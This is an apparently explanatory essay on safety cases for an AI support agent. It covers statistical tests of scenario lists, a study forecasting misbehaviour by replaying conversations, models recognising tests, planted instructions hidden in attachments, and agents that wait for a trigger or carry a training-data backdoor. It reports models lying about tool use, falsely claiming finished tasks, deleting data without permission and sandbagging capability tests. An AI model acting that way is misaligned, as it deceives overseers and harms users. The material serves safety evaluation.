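With each quarter of use and each new version of the support agent, the developer can compare the safety case with what happened. Comparing the predicted and actual number of harms is not a sufficient test of the list of scenarios, because the two can agree even when the list is poor.

Severe harm is too rare to count from one quarter to the next, so suppose the developer counts a lesser harm: small refunds paid to people who aren't entitled to them. The developer expects 10% of sessions to be refund requests and one in 500 of those to end in a wrong payment, or 20 wrong payments per 100,000 sessions. It then sees exactly 20 in 100,000 sessions. But refund requests made up only 5% of sessions and one in 250 of them ended in a wrong payment, so the two errors cancelled out. If refund requests rise to the expected 10% and the harm rate stays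 at one in 250, there will be 40 wrong payments per 100,000 sessions.

A forecast can also fail when the list is fine. If a new version of the agent makes twice as many mistakes in every scenario, the total doubles. The developer then needs new harm rates but can keep the same scenarios. The developer therefore has to gather evidence about the list separately from evidence about the rates.

### Four tests of the partition

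1. Few sessions in the new period belong to a type that sorters have not seen before.
2. Each scenario's share of sessions matches a forecast that the developer wrote down before release.
3. Each scenario's harm rate stays the same when the mix of sessions within it changes.
4. Forecasts that use the scenarios beat a simpler rival that ignores them.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the forecast for new types. It was 12 in 100,000 for the support agent, so the next 100,000 sessions should include about 12 whose types did not appear in the first 100,000. If sorters find 40, either customers are using the agent in new ways or the sorters have started to draw finer distinctions.

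A forecast of the shares needs a range as well as a number. If planted text appears in 10 of every 100,000 sessions, a sample of 100,000 will contain between 4 and 17 such sessions about 97% of the time. A count of 30 would therefore show that the share had risen, but a count of 15 would not, even though a real rise from 10 to 15 per 100,000 would push the completed case over its tolerance.

The developer can fix wrong shares fairly easily by putting the new ones into the sum. But the new total is right only if the harm rates still hold, so the third test is the most important of the four.

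For the last test, the simplest baseline is to assume that last quarter's overall harm rate will continue. If the scenario-based forecast is no more accurate than that, the extra work has not improved the prediction. A tie means little when the scenarios' shares and harm rates have stayed the same, because both methods then give the same forecast. The developer learns most from quarters in which the mix of sessions has changed a lot.

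### A scenario that should have been two

Suppose the developer examines 10,000 refund sessions and finds two wrong payments, both in the same language.

| Refund sessions | Number | Wrong payments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In that language | 500 | 2 | 1 in 250 |
| In all other languages | 9,500 | 0 | – |
| Total | 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |

If the language grows from 5% to 50% of refund sessions, the next 10,000 sessions will include 5,000 in that language and about 20 wrong payments. As with redirected refunds, the agent has not changed, but the scenario's harm rate rises tenfold, to one in 500. The company could cause this just by launching in another country.

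The size of the effect is

change in the scenario's harm rate = change in the group's share × (group's harm rate − harm rate in the rest of the scenario)

In this example, the increase is 45 percentage points times 1 in 250, or 18 extra wrong payments per 10,000 sessions. The developer should split a scenario if the largest plausible change of this kind would push the scenario over its allowance, as long as sorters can reliably recognise the group. If the language could never exceed 6% of refund sessions, the increase would be only 0.4 per 10,000, and a split might not be worth the extra testing.

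There were only two harms, and the developer went looking for a pattern, so the one it found may be a coincidence. If language makes no difference, the chance that both harms fall in a particular group with 5% of the sessions is one in 400. But if the developer also looked at countries, devices and times of day, and checked 40 groups of that size in all, the chance that at least one group contains both harms is roughly 10%.

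The developer should therefore define the new rows before collecting the sessions used to measure them. If the pattern was a coincidence, the old sessions would make that language look more dangerous than it is and all the others look safer, which could hide real risk in those other languages. With 750 new sessions in the language, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong payment if the true rate is one in 250, but only a 14% chance if it is one in 5,000. At 100,000 refund sessions a year, collecting those 750 would take about eight weeks.

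The company may be able to fix the cause, for example by extending a fraud filter that does not cover the language. This is better than splitting the scenario, but the developer then has to measure the harm rate again. All of this is relevant to severe harm only if the same weaknesses cause both small and large losses.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To find out whether a harm rate stays the same when the mix changes, the developer needs to observe one version of the agent on both mixes. Successive deployments rarely allow this, because the agent and its customers change over the same months. The developer could instead run one version on sessions from two different periods.

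Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did something close to this with ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They picked user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, kept each conversation up to that point, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Another model then graded each reply for the listed kinds, following fixed instructions, and the fraction it flagged became the forecast. After release, they applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

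The list had 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned what the model said to users, such as hateful or sexual content. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results, but one of the nine covered cases where the model remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of three earlier models in the GPT-5 series.

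For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March, before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared their forecasts with two alternatives. The first used "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its safety reports, but they cover only nine of the categories. The second assumed that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

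| Comparison | Cases | Simulation better or right | Rival better or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the rate changed at least 1.5 times (three releases) | 13 | 12 | Challenging prompts: 7 |
| Direction of change, all comparable cases (three releases) | 27 | 20 | Challenging prompts: 16 |
| Rate for GPT-5.4 | 9 | 6 | Challenging prompts: 3 |
| Rate for GPT-5.4 | 20 | 11 | Unchanged rates: 9 |
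| Rate for GPT-5.4, where it changed at least 1.5 times | 11 | 8 | Unchanged rates: 3 |
| Rate for GPT-5.4, where it changed less | 9 | 3 | Unchanged rates: 6 |

The first row is the study's best-known result. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those with no challenging prompts, the simulation got the direction of such changes right 84% of the time. That is a good record, but 13 cases are few, and only four of them come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, where the prompts had found no failures by any of the models and so could not predict a change, though it is fair to criticize a test that has stopped finding failures.

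Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would forecast rates better than assuming they stayed the same, but they report that it had no overall advantage. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Choosing those categories favors the simulation, though, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in each of them. The developer also doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

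The overall result also depends on how the researchers scored the forecasts. If a forecast gives a misbehaviour probability *p*, and graders find it in *K* of *N* replies, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and lower is better. This is a standard measure of how surprising the outcome was, but it gives common misbehaviours far more influence than rare ones. In the category for made-up facts, the simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies, the previous model had produced 268, and GPT-5.4 produced 322. That one category cost the simulation more than any other, and without it the average would have favoured the simulation. The researchers had originally copied the previous model's rate as 74 instead of 268, which made their own method look better, and they disclosed and corrected the mistake. A safety case about rare, severe harm needs a score that doesn't let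 common minor faults decide the result.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11, so the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate roughly tripled. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, gives a much smaller median error of 1.5 times. But a developer who relies on one forecast for one harm cannot know beforehand whether its error will be typical.

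The same grading model judged both the simulated and the real replies. That makes the comparison consistent, but it can hide an error common to both. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will look accurate.

### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to separate two sources of error. Apart from chance, these results can differ from GPT-5.4's real behaviour only because the simulation is unrealistic. If GPT-5.4 replies differently to its own users' messages than to messages sent to GPT-5.2, the difference must come from the change in conversations.

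Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers suspect that they ran the model on different software from what serves real users, and they have since corrected the mismatch. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

That second figure is the closest the study comes to the third test of a partition, because it shows one model's rates under two different mixes of conversations. It is encouraging for forecasting ordinary misbehaviour a few months ahead, but it would not be good enough for the support agent, whose completed case leaves no room within the tolerance for a rate to rise. The two sources of error can also partly cancel, so a good forecast does not prove that either is small.

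Rates also changed within a single deployment. In the median category, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than between successive models, though the largest differences were between models. OpenAI sometimes changed a model's standing instructions or other settings during a deployment, so user behaviour may explain only part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations instead of a long stretch of history. For the support agent, a harm rate measured in one quiet week could poorly predict even the following month's rate.

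All these results cover only part of ChatGPT use. The researchers excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, coding agents and anything sent through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The sample would therefore not include a support agent built on OpenAI's API. The researchers also excluded conversations with file attachments, where thieves targeting the support agent hide most of their planted text.

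### The smallest new behaviour the study could detect

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's real conversations at or above a rate of about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. They found none. The threshold assumes that the audit would detect any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 replies, and that there are at most ten new kinds. It also limits the total chance of missing one by bad luck to 5%, which allows 0.5% for each kind. A behaviour at the threshold rate would occur 20 times on average in the sample, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

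The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a behaviour that has occurred at least ten times. The evidence for this is one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later simulated that release and found that the audit would have caught the behaviour. They call this evidence limited because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour.

A threshold of one in 35,000 is also about 29 times the support agent's tolerance, and it applies per reply, while the tolerance applies per session. OpenAI says the simulation could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them.

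### Sampling situations instead of listing them

The study's 20 categories describe what the model did, whereas the support agent's rows describe the situation it was in. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations at random instead of listing situations, so each kind of situation appeared about as often as it does in real use, including kinds that nobody had described. Their method is therefore an alternative to a scenario list as well as a test of one.

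This alternative removes the need to estimate shares and leaves no remainder of unlisted situations. But it needs enormous samples to reach rare situations, which was the reason for listing planted text. Its list of misbehaviours is also incomplete, because graders count only those that somebody has defined. The prediction about new behaviours applies the first of the four tests to that list.

The method needs one more step to test a scenario list. The support agent's developer could replay last year's and this year's sessions through the same version of the agent, sort both sets into the existing rows, and compare the harm rates row by row. If the rate for refunds is much higher on this year's sessions, the mix of sessions within the refund row has changed. The developer could also use the unsorted replay as the simpler rival in the fourth test, where it would be much harder to beat than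 the assumption that nothing changes.

### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. Estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

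This is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old, and suggests that many misbehaviours in ordinary chat do not depend very strongly on who is chatting or about what. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), using a slightly different set of models and categories, found a clear exception in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The errors were about 37 times as large for the six misbehaviours most closely tied to using tools and carrying out long tasks, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

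A company without its own records might use public conversations to roughly estimate how often an agent says something it shouldn't, but those conversations would be a poor basis for estimating how often it sends money to the wrong person.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the loss was greatest for concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

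### What happened at the next release

A forecast is useful as a test only if somebody checks it afterwards. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company had changed its simulation too much by the next release to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks. To test a partition across several deployments, a developer has to keep using the old sorting rule and grading instructions alongside any new ones, even if the new ones are better.

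The card does include a check on the simulation itself. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and reported four changes as statistically significant, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have finished a task. For each category that did not change, the test has up to a 10% chance of reporting a change. OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once, so one or two of the four changes may be due to chance.

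In the simulation of coding agents used inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This is a success, but some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based purely on use of the old model.

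### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The 1,000 planted-text tests in the completed case provide much weaker evidence if the agent can recognise them. In the worst case, the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so those tests provide no evidence about its behaviour with real thieves. If it recognises half of the 1,000 tests, 500 informative tests remain and the upper bound on the harm rate doubles from 3 to 6 in 1,000. If it recognises 99%, ten informative tests remain and the bound rises to 26%.

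Recognition rates that high are realistic. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2 at work and asked whether each was a test or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that 5.1% of replayed conversations were labelled as tests.

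A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the task, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of traditional alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within 2.6 times the real rate. A model can notice a test without writing that down, so these figures are lower limits on awareness.

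Replay seems to work less well for newer models that use tools. *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports very little reasoning about grading or monitoring in replayed conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers 54,218 replayed coding tasks from inside the company. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so some of the gap may reflect how Astra reasons rather than how realistic the replay was. Comparing the replays with Astra's own real sessions would settle the question.

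The tools are one source of unrealism. If a new model could act on live systems during a replay, it could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 internal coding sessions. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. For Astra the rate was 42.6%. OpenAI considers this measure a better guide to realism than the gap in awareness.

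In the Astra simulation, monitors flagged 34 tasks for seriously unwanted actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference remained after excluding tasks in which either model mentioned a test. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it detected that it was being watched, but it doesn't rule out that Astra detected this without mentioning it.

Outside testers were cautious about their own, more artificial tests of Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found written awareness of being tested in 41–51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute raised the possibility that its tests might overstate the danger. Astra attacked outside targets in some simulated cybersecurity exercises, but it often considered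 that the exercises might be simulated, and it may attack only when it correctly believes that nothing is real.

Unexpected events can also make a model suspicious. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives tool errors and files that change without warning as examples, and says they have this effect in real use as well as in simulations. For the support agent, an outage in the fraud filter is one of the most dangerous moments, and it may also be when the agent is most likely to think the customer isn't real.

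### Replay for the support agent

If the company keeps its records, the developer can run each new version of the agent on a year's worth of sessions, about a million, without waiting a year. Three years of records would supply the three million clean sessions needed to meet the tolerance, at least for use that resembles the archive. The archive would include unlisted sessions in the proportion in which they actually occur, and few of the messages would look like tests because real customers wrote them.

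However, the customer's messages in a replay cannot change in response to the new agent. A real thief who is refused will change his story and try again, but the replay contains only what he sent to the previous agent. Simulating further turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts in early trials, though those forecasts were about common misbehaviour, mostly with users who were not trying to defeat the model, whereas the later messages may matter most for theft.

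Planted text is also too rare in the archive. A year's sessions would include about 100 examples, and 100 replays without harm would show only that the harm rate is below about 3%, ten times what the completed case allows. The developer could hide new instructions in copies of real customers' invoices, which would look more natural than messages written from scratch, and then check whether the agent can tell the altered sessions from the originals. But the developer would still be writing the instructions, and even the 100 real examples came from thieves trying to fool an earlier agent.

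## Carrying past evidence over to a new model, new tools or new users

After a year on the support line, the agent has handled a million sessions without severe harm. The company now wants to move to a newer model, let the agent send emails and open the line to customers in another country. It would like to count those sessions as evidence in the new safety case, because collecting another million would take another year. How strongly they support the new case depends on which changes the company makes.

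### What has to stay the same

Past sessions can predict future ones only if the system, its tools and permissions, and its users stay much the same. The chance of harm must also not depend on the record itself, as it would if a year without harm made people careless.

The system includes everything that shaped the record. Suppose the agent approved 12 fraudulent bulk payments during the year and staff rejected all 12. The clean record is evidence about the agent and the staff together, because without the staff review the company would have had 12 severe harms. A supplier may also update a rented model without changing its name, which can make a change of model hard to notice. To detect one, the developer can rerun the same few hundred old sessions every night and look for a sudden change in how often the agent pays or refuses.

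Tools and permissions can change while the model stays the same. Such a change shows up in the logs as a kind of tool call, or a sequence of calls, that no earlier log contains. A loosened permission may not show up until the agent uses it, so the developer should also compare the current settings with those in the safety case.

When the users change, the scenarios' shares change and sorters find more new types of session than the Good–Turing estimate predicts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in one environment. At the time, nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Replaying conversations from two periods through one model begins to address that problem, at least for common misbehaviour.

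Changes caused by the safety record itself are the hardest to detect, because the count of harms stays at zero while the danger grows. After a year without recorded harm, managers may raise the refund limit and reviewers may stop reading closely. The developer has to track the limit and test the reviewers directly. If reviewers caught all 90 planted frauds in spring but only 80 of 90 in autumn, the spring sessions no longer represent the present system.

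### What a clean record proves by itself

Littlewood and Strigini calculate what someone with no prior opinion should expect of a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of no failure over a further period of equal length is one half, so after a million clean sessions the support agent would have only an even chance of another clean million. A requirement for critical aircraft systems at the time was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, an even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion clean hours first, or about 114,000 years for one machine.

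Fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th failure and the 130th. The program became 3.6 times as reliable, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later fixes remove faults that rarely caused failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be.

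Zhao and colleagues warn that growth models can occasionally be seriously wrong, even for a system whose failures they usually predict well. A developer would be relying on such a model if they extrapolated the agent's improvement from one version to the next.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better statistics cannot remove the limit, because the problem is a lack of evidence. Replay lets AI developers collect clean sessions more easily than Littlewood and Strigini envisaged, but the sessions still have to resemble future use.

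### Adding a prior belief

To claim more than the record alone supports, the developer has to add a belief from another source. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible harm rate, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that the developer can defend, and assumes the worst about everything else.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, start from a single statement of confidence. For the support agent, the statement might be that the developer is 90% confident the new model's harm rate is at most one in a million per session. The developer assumes nothing about the other 10%. Many distributions of belief fit that statement, and the method finds the one with the highest expected harm rate after *n* sessions without harm.

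They prove that this least favourable prior has only two points. It puts the 90% at exactly one in a million, the highest rate the statement allows, and the 10% at a single higher rate, *z*. If *z* were 1, the first clean session would rule it out, and if it were barely above one in a million, it would hardly raise the average. The worst value lies in between, high enough to raise the average but low enough to remain plausible after a clean record. For short records, it is roughly 1/*n*.

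With *y* for one in a million, the expected harm rate is

[0.9 × *y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ + 0.1 × *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ] / [0.9 × (1 − *y*)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − *z*)ⁿ]

For 10,000 clean sessions, the worst *z* is about 1.05 in 10,000. An agent with harm rate *y* would produce such a record with probability 0.990, and an agent with harm rate *z* with probability 0.350. The calculation is then:

- Top: 0.9 × 0.990 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.350 × 0.000105 ≈ 0.00000457
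- Bottom: 0.9 × 0.990 + 0.1 × 0.350 ≈ 0.926
- Result: about 4.9 in a million

The developer can find *z* by trying values in a spreadsheet until the result stops rising. At the maximum, *z* equals (1 + *n* × result) / (*n* + 1), so the developer can use this formula to check the answer.

| Clean sessions | Least favourable rate for the other 10% | Expected harm rate per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
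| 0 | every session | about 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 88,000 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 490,000 | 1.04 |

Most of the fall in the expected rate comes from the first 10,000 sessions, less than four days of the company's traffic. The expected rate never falls below one in a million, because the prior gives no probability to lower rates. The support agent's tolerance is also one in a million, so with this prior alone no record would bring the expected rate below that tolerance.

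The developer could get below the tolerance by defending a stronger belief. With 90% confidence in a rate of at most one in *two* million, 100,000 clean sessions would bring the expected rate to about 0.9 in a million. The developer could instead assign 50 of the original 90 percentage points of confidence to severe harm being impossible, a rate of exactly zero. The same sessions would then bring the expected rate to about 0.8 in a million, and it would keep falling towards zero as the record grew. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably believe this of a simple program with a formal proof of its correctness. Nobody could claim it of a language model, though they might claim it of the payment limit around one.

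These figures are expected rates, not 95% upper bounds. Bishop and colleagues also warn that the worst prior for one question may not be the worst for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. For the support agent after 100,000 clean sessions, treating 1.4 in a million as the true rate gives an estimated 25% chance of a clean year. Using the worst prior for that question gives 34%.

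### Where the initial 90% comes from

Most of the strength of this argument comes from the developer's initial 90% confidence that the harm rate is at most one in a million, which the clean sessions can't establish. An agent with a harm rate of one in a million has a 90% chance of 100,000 clean sessions, and an agent with twice that rate has an 82% chance, so the record barely helps to distinguish them. If the other 10% of the developer's belief lies just above one in a million, no number of clean sessions will noticeably raise the developer's confidence above 90%.

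Starting with too much confidence makes the expected rate too low. After 100,000 clean sessions, the expected rate is 3.8 in a million if only 50% confidence was justified, and 12 in a million if only 10% was. The developer must also avoid counting evidence twice. For example, replays of old conversations that were used to arrive at the 90% can't also be counted among the *n* clean sessions.

A good track record is one possible source. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. With no prior opinion of the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the company would need eight successful releases in a row to reach 90%. A release counts as a success only if its harm rate was at most one in a million, and establishing that would take about three million sessions without harm for each release. The new model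 must also resemble the old ones in whatever made them safe, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity even for ordinary software.

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain shows how hard it can be to agree on a starting belief. Bishop and colleagues report that its shutdown software was required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Engineers then reviewed the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because they could make a stronger claim for a simpler hardware backup. Later testing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

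The support agent's developer should probably do the same. A payment limit outside the agent is easier to verify than a model, and it lets the developer claim less about the model in the safety case. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly suggests that prior confidence in a self-driving car could rest on a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning.

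### Replacing the model with a version thought to be better

Companies usually replace a model because they believe the new one is better, and regulators in other fields accept arguments that a new system is at least as safe as an existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified review for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French railway law requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before.

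*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to combine an assessor's confidence that the old system's failure rate was below a stated level with their confidence that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the doubts about the two claims add up. If the support agent's developer is 95% confident that the old agent's failure rate was below one in a million and 95% confident that the new agent is no worse, they can be at least 90% confident that the new agent's rate is also below one in a million.

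In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. With no tests of the new system, its expected failure rate could be as high as 11%. This upper limit falls to about 0.5% after ten tests without a failure, and to 0.104% after 1,000. The limit can't fall below 0.1%, the level claimed for the old system, unless the assessor also believes that both systems might be perfect.

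Littlewood and colleagues show that applying the developer's beliefs about the old agent unchanged to the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new one is certain to be no worse. Suppose the developer gave the old agent a 90% chance of a harm rate of one in a million and a 10% chance of one in 100. If those beliefs carry over unchanged, 10,000 clean sessions with the new agent practically rule out the rate of one in 100, and the expected rate appears to be one in a million. But the new model may have reduced one in 100 to one in 10,000, which testing could easily miss. An agent with that rate has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 sessions cleanly, so the expected rate after those sessions would be about 4.9 in a million.

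The developer also needs evidence that the new model is no worse. Newer models sometimes are, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on unwanted actions in coding work. Average scores are little help, because a model can get better at ordinary refunds while becoming more likely to follow planted text. The developer should compare the models row by row.

### New tools

A new tool creates situations that don't appear in any earlier records. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists services added after release among the things that make a system's behaviour harder to predict. Adding the email tool to the support agent, for example, can undo much of its safety case.

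In the completed case, account questions had an allowance of zero because the agent had read-only access and a limit on records. Within those limits, it might still read a few hundred records a day for honest purposes. Once it has an email tool, it can send what it reads to anyone, and a thief might collect the records over many sessions. The zero is no longer justified, and account questions, which needed no tests before, now need about 2.7 million clean sessions, or three years of traffic, even if they are given the whole tolerance.

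Replaying old conversations provides only part of the evidence needed. If the developer gives the new agent a simulated email tool, the replays may show that it sends emails nobody asked for. But they will show little about how it handles requests for email, because customers knew the old agent couldn't send any and almost never asked. After the launch, people will ask for statements to be sent to a new address, and thieves will ask for other people's statements.

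Tools can also do things in combination that none of them could do alone. For example, an agent that can read a customer's attachment and send an email can pass on hidden instructions to a colleague's agent. Three tools make three pairs to consider, and six make 15, before counting longer sequences. After the breaches of 2026, the developer should check what a tool can actually reach as well as what it is for.

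The company can keep using much of its old evidence if it restricts where the new tool works. Suppose a separate program enables email only after a customer has passed an identity check, and the agent cannot override that program. Sessions where the customer hasn't passed the check are still like the old ones, so the company needs new evidence only for sessions where email is available.

### Attackers who look for the weakest scenario

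A scenario's past share predicts its future share only if people have no reason to move between scenarios. Thieves have a very good reason.

Suppose 100 sessions in every million are attempted thefts. Ninety-five use methods that work once in 1,000 tries, and five use an unusual kind of attachment that works once in 50. The expected number of severe harms is 95/1,000 + 5/50, or about 0.2 per million sessions, a fifth of the tolerance. If every thief switches to the attachment, the number rises to 100/50, or two per million, even though the harm rate in each scenario and the number of thieves haven't changed. Success would probably attract more thieves, and ten times as many attempts would mean 20 harms per million.

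For deliberate attacks, the developer should therefore apply the success rate of the *best* known method to every attempt. In the example, this gives a figure ten times higher, which is a better guide to what could happen within a month. It also makes closing the attachment route the first priority, because that would reduce the worst case to 0.1 per million, whereas halving the success rate of the other methods would leave it at two per million.

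The number of attempts is also uncertain, because a thief can try again. A method that works once in 50 tries has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100. If the agent uses a model that anyone can rent, the thief can also rehearse against a separate copy, and the company's logs will contain only the final version. Limiting failed requests per customer helps only with attempts that reach the company.

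A long period without attacks through a route is weak evidence that the route is safe, since thieves may not have found it yet. A burst of similar failures, such as the same odd attachment from 30 new accounts, is often the first sign that they have. By then the old share is out of date, and the developer should recalculate the total as if all thieves knew about the method.

### Good behaviour until a condition arises

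An agent might behave well until the refund limit passes a certain amount, a particular phrase appears, or it concludes that nobody is monitoring it. The cause could be deliberate deception by the model or an ordinary date-handling bug in software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, telephone switches in the US Bell system reportedly met a target of at most three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

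Until the condition arises, an agent waiting for it produces the same clean record as a completely safe one, so the record can't change the odds between them. If the developer thought a safe agent was 50 times as likely as a waiting one before the first session, that ratio should be the same after ten million clean sessions.

A long clean record can even be a reason for more suspicion. Suppose the developer gives a 99% chance to an ordinary agent whose harm rate is exactly one in a million, and 1% to an agent that waits for a particular condition before causing harm. The ordinary agent has less than a 1% chance of completing five million sessions without harm, but the waiting agent is certain to do so if its condition doesn't arise. After five million clean sessions, the developer should put the chance of a waiting agent at about 60%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated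 Tests* (2022) finds a related effect in conservative Bayesian inference. When an assessor doubts that test results are independent, more failure-free tests can eventually lower confidence in a reliability claim.

The effect disappears if the system may be free of faults. Suppose the developer assigns a probability of 50% to an agent that never causes severe harm, 49% to the ordinary agent and 1% to the waiting one. The probability of a waiting agent then stays below 2% however long the clean record becomes. It also never falls, so the developer has to base the initial 1% on something other than the record.

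One reply is that deliberate waiting requires abilities that developers can test for. The model has to recognise when to act, hide its plan until then, and be able to cause the harm. If it lacks any one of these abilities, the developer can rule out deliberate waiting without a long track record. Google DeepMind's case that a model was incapable of scheming took this approach.

The reply was more convincing for weaker models. Current models can recognise many tests when asked, so a developer can seldom argue that a model could not tell testing from real use. A model that can deceive might also do badly on ability tests on purpose. Training it on the test tasks can help reveal what it can do, but a poor score may still mean only that the testers failed to bring out the ability. A finding that a model lacks an ability also can't be carried over to the next model, or to the same model once it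 has a tool that makes up for the missing skill, such as a notebook where the agent can leave itself messages between sessions.

A model needs hardly any ability to act on a simple trigger. If someone has slipped examples into its training data that link a certain phrase to paying out, the model only has to follow the pattern. Tests of deception would miss both this kind of trigger and the date fault, which requires no planning.

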